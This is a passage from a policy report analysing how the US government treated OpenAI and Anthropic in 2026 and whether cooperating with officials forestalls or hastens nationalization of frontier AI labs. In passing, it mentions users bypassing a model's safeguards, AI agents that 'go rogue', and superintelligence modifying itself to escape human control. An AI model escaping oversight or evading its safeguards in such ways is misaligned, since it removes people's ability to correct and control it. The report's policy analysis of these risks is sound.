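The administration made several decisions in June that affected how labs release and maintain their models. One was the executive order that created the voluntary 30-day testing channel. If a new model leads the field for about three months, a lab that uses the channel could lose a third of that time, unless it can run the government's tests alongside its own.

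The same month, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, including Fable 5. Constantin notes that developers in India lost access overnight. The suspension was temporary, but it shows how quickly officials could take a commercial product off the market. Anthropic had needed four weeks to win its first court order against the February bans, and a delay that long would matter a lot to a lab whose models go out of date within months.

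The stated reason for the suspension was a suspected weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, so it may not have been another punishment for resisting the Pentagon. The order did not cover OpenAI's models, but a fair comparison would need a case in which officials found a similar weakness in an OpenAI model and took no action.

A third decision restricted cooperative labs more than resistant ones. In a June memo, Trump barred suppliers from disabling, weakening or modifying a model that the military depended on unless the government approved first. The rule did not apply to labs that did no military work, but it let officials block changes to some products from OpenAI, which had just expanded its classified work.

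Requiring a lab to get permission before changing a model is a narrow form of soft nationalization as defined here. OpenAI had kept its good standing, and in return the state had gained more control over its military products. The Pentagon had complained that it lacked this kind of control over Claude.

### Trump's talk of equity stakes

On 5 June, Trump said that the government might take shares in the leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He said this would make the public partners in the AI revolution and "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

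Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", while Anthropic was "sitting it out", according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each company. Half of OpenAI would have been worth $425 billion at its $850 billion valuation.

Donating even 1 percent of OpenAI would have cost $8.5 billion, more than 40 times the ceiling on the Pentagon contract the company won in 2025. A company would not give away that much to win military sales of that size. It might do so to head off something worse, such as Sanders's plan, or to reduce public anger about jobs and inequality. Of everything OpenAI considered in 2026, the donation looks most like paying for protection against the state. But by June the president and a prominent senator were both openly discussing public ownership,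 so OpenAI did not need special foresight about AGI to consider donating.

The main precedent was Intel. In August 2025 the government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker, mostly by turning grants it had already promised into shares. It took no seat on the board, and Intel's managers stayed in charge.

The frontier labs had no comparable grants for the government to convert. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) notes that Trump had also taken a stake in IBM, but that no legal mechanism existed for his AI plan. The government could have bought shares with money from Congress or accepted them as a gift. Taking shares without consent would have raised the question of just compensation.

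By the autumn, the idea of the government taking stakes in AI labs had not advanced far. When TIME asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that," according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026), published on 1 October. In the same interview, he threatened penalties over AI agents that go rogue. He was considering stakes in both OpenAI, which had pleased him, and Anthropic, which he had tried to ban, so cooperating had not obviously given OpenAI more protection against a government stake than Anthropic had.

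### Comparing the two companies

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Military contracts | Gained an agreement for classified work | Lost nearly all its classified work by September |
| Other government business | No ban | A ban on use by all agencies, which a court blocked |
| Freedom to release models | Voluntary testing, and government approval for changes to models the military depends on | Voluntary testing, and two models temporarily suspended |
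| Legal exposure | No supply-chain designation | Two designations, one upheld and one struck down |
| Ownership | Possible donation of shares, with a government stake under discussion | Not part of the donation plan, but a government stake also under discussion |

OpenAI clearly did better on contracts and avoided a costly legal fight. The difference is smaller for control over models and hard to see for ownership, the two things a lab would care about most if it expected the state to take control of AGI.

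Even the difference in contracts may have a lot to do with personalities. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of arrogance and betrayal. A lab with the same two restrictions but a chief executive whom officials liked might have lost only a contract. Amodei's public criticism makes it hard to separate the consequences of refusing from those of offending the president.

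The contracts also differed in ways that outsiders cannot fully assess. If OpenAI secured enforceable limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, then a friendly lab can get terms that officials deny to one they distrust. If its limits only restated the law, OpenAI gave up what Anthropic was defending and got better treatment in return.

One administration made all these decisions, and it had unusually strong views about both companies. A different president might have punished neither lab, or might have distrusted OpenAI because of its closeness to Trump.

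The comparison has a more basic flaw as a test of the expectation motive, because both labs had cooperated early. They signed the same White House commitments in 2023, agreed to the same government tests in 2024 and won contracts with the same maximum value in 2025. Washington began treating them differently when one refused a specific demand. The events of 2026 therefore show the consequences of refusing, but are much weaker evidence of whether it had been worthwhile to start cooperating in 2023.

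xAI did not sign the original White House commitments or join the testing agreements of August 2024, yet it won a Pentagon contract in July 2025 with the same $200 million ceiling as the other labs' contracts. A latecomer could apparently catch up quite easily. But xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had a prominent place at Trump's inauguration, and most latecomers would not have that kind of access.

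## Whether accommodation forestalls or hastens nationalization

A lab that courts officials because it fears a takeover may change how likely the takeover is. In the bargaining example, cooperation could benefit a lab's owners even if it made state control more likely, but they would still want to know whether it did. By early December 2026 Washington did not own or run any frontier lab, so there are no takeovers to study. The effect of cooperation depends on what officials would gain and lose from a takeover, and how cooperation changes both.

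### Giving officials what they want without a takeover

Officials gain less from owning a lab if they can already test its new models, learn what it plans to train and rely on it to supply their agencies. The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington towards much tighter control: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Cooperation helps most in preventing officials from learning about an advance too late, because a lab can brief them before each large training run, but it can't stop a Chinese lab from catching up.

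Early access also does little for officials who want to keep a capability from others. Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, but less than two years later the government suspended Fable 5 because it worried about what users could do once they bypassed the safeguards.

Labs that cooperate might also obtain milder rules. The June 2026 executive order rejected a licensing system in favor of voluntary testing, and the 2024 agreements gave opponents of licensing a working alternative to point to. But the administration disliked regulation and may have rejected licensing even without that example.

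Finally, cooperation might make officials less alarmed. Casey Newton relies on this when he says that OpenAI's Pentagon agreement could take pressure off the whole industry. But as Wilkins quotes him, Newton assumed that other AI companies would sign on, and Anthropic did not. Within four months the government had suspended two of Anthropic's models, and President Trump had talked of taking shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

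Still, the Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Officials may have dropped the idea because OpenAI had offered them a substitute. If so, OpenAI's cooperation reduced the need to coerce Anthropic, although Anthropic lost its military business anyway.

### How cooperation could bring a takeover closer

Cooperation can make the military more dependent on AI labs. Armed forces that plan operations with a model they don't control have reason to want guaranteed access and the power to overrule the supplier. The Cairo Review predicts that the state will demand both once frontier models become central to cyber operations, targeting or logistics. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly fits this pattern, since the contract's restrictions on Claude mattered to the defense secretary only because the military wanted to use Claude.

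But the Pentagon was able to change suppliers within months, so it depended on frontier AI more than on any particular lab. A takeover would be more tempting if one lab were far ahead of its rivals and refused what officials asked. The Cairo Review likewise expects Beijing to consider harsher measures against a Chinese lab that is both indispensable and resistant to guidance.

Early oversight may also set precedents, because a later proposal can reuse an earlier definition and demand much more. In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same general threshold as in Biden's revoked order. The order required developers to file reports, but the bill would require them to give the Energy Department their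 code, training data and model weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. However, Biden imposed the reporting duty, so the precedent did not come from anything the labs had volunteered.

Officials also learn from working with a lab. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. Officials who see firsthand what a model can do may decide it is too important to leave in private hands. They may also learn how much the lab depends on a few people who could resign, which is a reason not to take it over.

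The labs' own descriptions of AI may matter more than their contracts. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public and gave it to selected companies and organizations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review argues that by doing so the company conceded the central premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. In Hard Fork's *At the Pentagon, OpenAI is In and Anthropic Is Out* (2026), Kevin Roose said Dario Amodei used to buy every employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. According to Roose, Amodei believed AI models would become as important to national security as nuclear weapons, and that the government would want to use them on its own terms. This account is secondhand, but it fits what Amodei said in 2024 about the state "stewarding" the most dangerous models.

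Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He says he recommends his company's chips to his family but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody. He also has a financial interest in rejecting the comparison, because it encourages export controls that could limit Nvidia's sales. Whether or not he is right, a lab can warn that AI is like a weapon while refusing defense work, or do defense work without giving that warning. Meta, for example, talked about aircraft maintenance when it opened Llama to the military. If such warnings lead to a takeover, accommodation is therefore only partly to blame.

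Cooperation could also alarm China. The Cairo Review says that Chinese analysts see the engineers at the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that the US government will not let private values override its security demands. If the Chinese government responded by increasing its control over Chinese labs, American officials might want more control over American ones.

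All these effects could occur together. Suppose a takeover happens only if officials want more control, cannot get it any other way, and think the benefits of a takeover outweigh its drawbacks. The percentages below are invented, and each assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| | Lab holds out | Lab cooperates, and access mostly satisfies officials | Lab cooperates, but officials want more than access |
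|---|---|---|---|
| Officials want more control | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| They cannot get it without a takeover | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| They think a takeover is worth the cost | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of a takeover | 15% | 12.6% | 21% |

In both cases, cooperation makes officials more interested in control and makes a takeover easier. It still lowers the overall chance of a takeover if the figure in the second row is below about 36 percent. So whether cooperation forestalls a takeover depends heavily on whether officials can get what they want while the lab stays private.

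### Control without ownership

Cooperation might instead change the form that state control takes. The Cairo Review describes a staged path from reporting duties to defense work, in which officials consider seizure only if the earlier stages fail to satisfy them or a crisis occurs. Those stages could prepare the way for a takeover or serve as a substitute for one.

The Cairo Review argues that accommodation is more likely to replace nationalization than to hasten it. It predicts that the labs will end up much like defense contractors, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reports and a duty to put the government first in a crisis. An outright takeover would raise disputes over compensation, liability and intellectual property that nobody could settle quickly.

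China offers some support for the view that accommodation forestalls nationalization. Beijing can already steer its labs through model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and party channels, which reduces its need to own them. But Chinese companies have little choice about accepting these controls, so their experience doesn't suggest that a company can avoid nationalization by volunteering to cooperate.

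People also disagree about what to call such control. Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, said that a Defense Production Act order forcing the company to make a version of Claude that did the government's bidding would have "effectively" nationalized or partly nationalized it. Under the narrower definition used here, such an order would have been soft nationalization.

It is hard to tell from ownership alone whether cooperation has forestalled state control or only changed its form, since a cooperative lab stays private either way. It is more useful to look at what happens when such a lab later refuses a request. If cooperation forestalls control, officials' demands should level off once they have access, and the lab should be able to refuse further requests without serious harm. If it only changes the form of control, the demands should keep growing, and refusing them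 should become more damaging to the lab.

The events of 2026 better fit the view that accommodation changes the form of state control. Officials tried to cut Anthropic off from the whole government over one refusal, despite its years of cooperation, and Trump's June memo tightened control over the labs that still supplied the military. But the same administration did both, and it also disliked Anthropic for other reasons. A fairer test would be how the government responds if OpenAI refuses something important, such as a request to delay a commercial release.

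### What a takeover would cost

Officials might hold back from a takeover because it could ruin the lab. jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to train a version of Claude without its built-in refusals. The staff comply, but take twice as long as usual. Three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior researchers who work on making models behave as intended. Investors lower the company's valuation because of the political risk, so it struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government cannot let it fail, so it guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats and more classified work. Security clearances divide the staff, customers leave, and officials end up controlling a lab that has fallen behind the frontier.

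Anthropic's public fight with the Pentagon has not led to the financial decline jhallard feared. By November 2026 the company was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its stock market listing, according to Porcaro. Hard Fork's hosts also saw early signs that some consumers were switching from ChatGPT to Claude over the dispute. A confrontation with the state is evidently not enough to start the decline, but a court blocked much of the punishment and nobody forced Anthropic to retrain Claude, so the more damaging steps remain untested.

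jhallard's argument works best if the government takes over one lab and leaves the others alone, because researchers can then join a competitor. If it took over every leading lab at once, they would have to go abroad, work on open models or leave the field. In a war, many might decide to stay.

Automation could weaken the researchers' position further, as jhallard acknowledges. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that AI models were getting closer to improving themselves without human intervention.

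Defense work may also make a takeover easier. Employees who object to it are likely to leave early or never join, and those who remain are more likely to accept working for the state. Some of them also gain security clearances and experience with government rules through classified projects. A lab that cooperates to protect itself could therefore be weakening one of its better protections, the threat of mass resignation.

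That threat also deters officials only if they believe it. jhallard thinks governments will struggle to observe what keeps a lab at the frontier, such as unwritten knowledge and the speed of its research, and will look at benchmarks and compliance checklists instead. Officials might then carry out a takeover that defeats its own purpose. Close contact with a lab could correct this misunderstanding, which is a reason to cooperate.

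The price of a takeover may be less of an obstacle than it looks. Porcaro gives the example of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each, which the government could take outright for $200 million or control for $102 million by taking 51 percent. At Anthropic's target valuation, 51 percent would cost $714 billion. But the government could try to reduce that cost by seizing only the special shares that control Anthropic's board and stockholder votes, since they carry no right to its profits.

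Porcaro thinks the compensation might be far less than $1.4 trillion. Ordinary shareholders might have a weak claim because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its directors may put its mission ahead of profit. The prospectus also warns investors that the trust may act against their financial interests.

He concedes that this approach would be fairly novel and that judges might be sceptical. Control of Anthropic is clearly worth something, but a court would have little basis for pricing it. If the court valued control at a tenth of the company's worth, the government would owe $140 billion. A president who acted without Congress would also face the objection that defeated Truman in court in 1952.

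Even if the government seized a lab cheaply, running it could be expensive, because the lab would have enormous computing bills and investors might refuse to provide more money. If researchers also left, the lab would decline even though the government could appoint its board. Porcaro's argument implies that acquiring control would cost less, but it does not address jhallard's point about keeping the lab at the frontier.

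OpenAI has a similar weakness, because a nonprofit with 26 percent of its stock appoints the whole board. If the government had to pay for the entire stake, it would owe about $221 billion at OpenAI's June valuation of $850 billion.

Cooperation would not change these prices much. It could make officials less willing to pay them, but only for some of the reasons for nationalization that Porcaro considers. Good relations would help if the danger was that Anthropic might anger the government again, but much less if the company was close to an especially dangerous technology or a war had broken out.

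### Calls for public ownership

Politicians and commentators have many reasons for wanting public control that have little to do with the military. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department draw up options for Congress, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill defines superintelligence partly by its potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control, so the senators were worried about losing control of AI as well as about foreign enemies.

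The same clause appears in a discussion draft that the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released in March 2026. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reports that she had been working with the White House on the draft. This does not show that the White House wanted to nationalize anything, since the draft ran to nearly 300 pages and covered everything from children's safety to data-centre permits. The White House also published its own, much lighter framework two days after the draft's release. Both the bill and the draft call for a study of options rather than the takeover of a lab.

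The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects to the study and to the demand for model weights. It points out that hackers broke into the Energy Department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. In July 2025 foreign hackers also breached a plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons. These failures weaken Leopold Aschenbrenner's case that the state should take charge because labs cannot keep out spies. They also suggest that a lab should be careful about how much it hands over voluntarily.

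Schneier and Sanders want public ownership only if OpenAI and Anthropic fail financially. They think the companies could fail because models lose most of their value within months and competitors give away similar ones. Defense revenue could in principle keep the companies solvent and prevent the takeover Schneier and Sanders propose, but a contract worth at most $200 million would make little difference. They want AI to serve the public and regard the pursuit of AGI as fanciful, so a lab could not satisfy them by being useful to the Pentagon.

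The journalist Spencer Ackerman relies more heavily on the companies' defense work in his case for nationalization, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. His follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, describes the industry as "embedding itself within the Security State". He also cites job losses and AI researchers' own warnings of human extinction. He wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying, but the Act no longer allows requisition and the Constitution requires compensation.

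Ackerman wrote that he wanted the American left to "get comfortable" with taking industries away from their owners, so he evidently thought it wasn't yet. Several recent books on the technology industry had inspired him, but none proposed nationalization.

Defense work therefore probably increases this demand slightly on the left, where it adds to distrust of the companies. It may weaken the demand among officials and conservatives who mainly want the labs to help the military. Alex Karp warned about the combination of refusing to help the military and eliminating white-collar jobs, and a defense contract addresses only the refusal. It also does nothing for voters who want a share of the profits or fear that people will lose control of AI.

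An offer of shares responds more directly to the demand for a share of the profits. Sam Altman suggested that every leading AI company give the government 5 percent of its equity, according to the *Financial Times* report described by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. OpenAI's stake would be worth $42.5 billion at its June valuation. The proposed percentage is a tenth of what Senator Bernie Sanders wanted. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the labs may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make money. A government that owned shares would lose money if the companies failed, so it would have a reason to support them even if nobody had proposed a takeover.

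The offer could also make larger demands easier to defend. If the labs accepted that the public deserved 5 percent, Sanders could say they were disputing only the amount. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026) mocks Republicans for calling Democrats socialists during Biden's presidency and then giving the government stakes in private firms. Because a socialist senator and a Republican president were both interested in shares, a lab could not count on either party to oppose the idea.

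In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes any government stake or profit-sharing in AI companies, even when the companies propose it. He calls these arrangements "soft" nationalization, using the term more broadly than this report does. He argues that a government that owned part of these companies would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, which would harm competition and innovation. The government's stake in Intel came without a board seat, which shows that an owner need not interfere so much, though a government with shares in several competing labs would have more opportunity to favor one. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. Taxes could meet part of the demand for a public share of the profits without giving officials a vote in the companies,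 but Congress would have to pass them.
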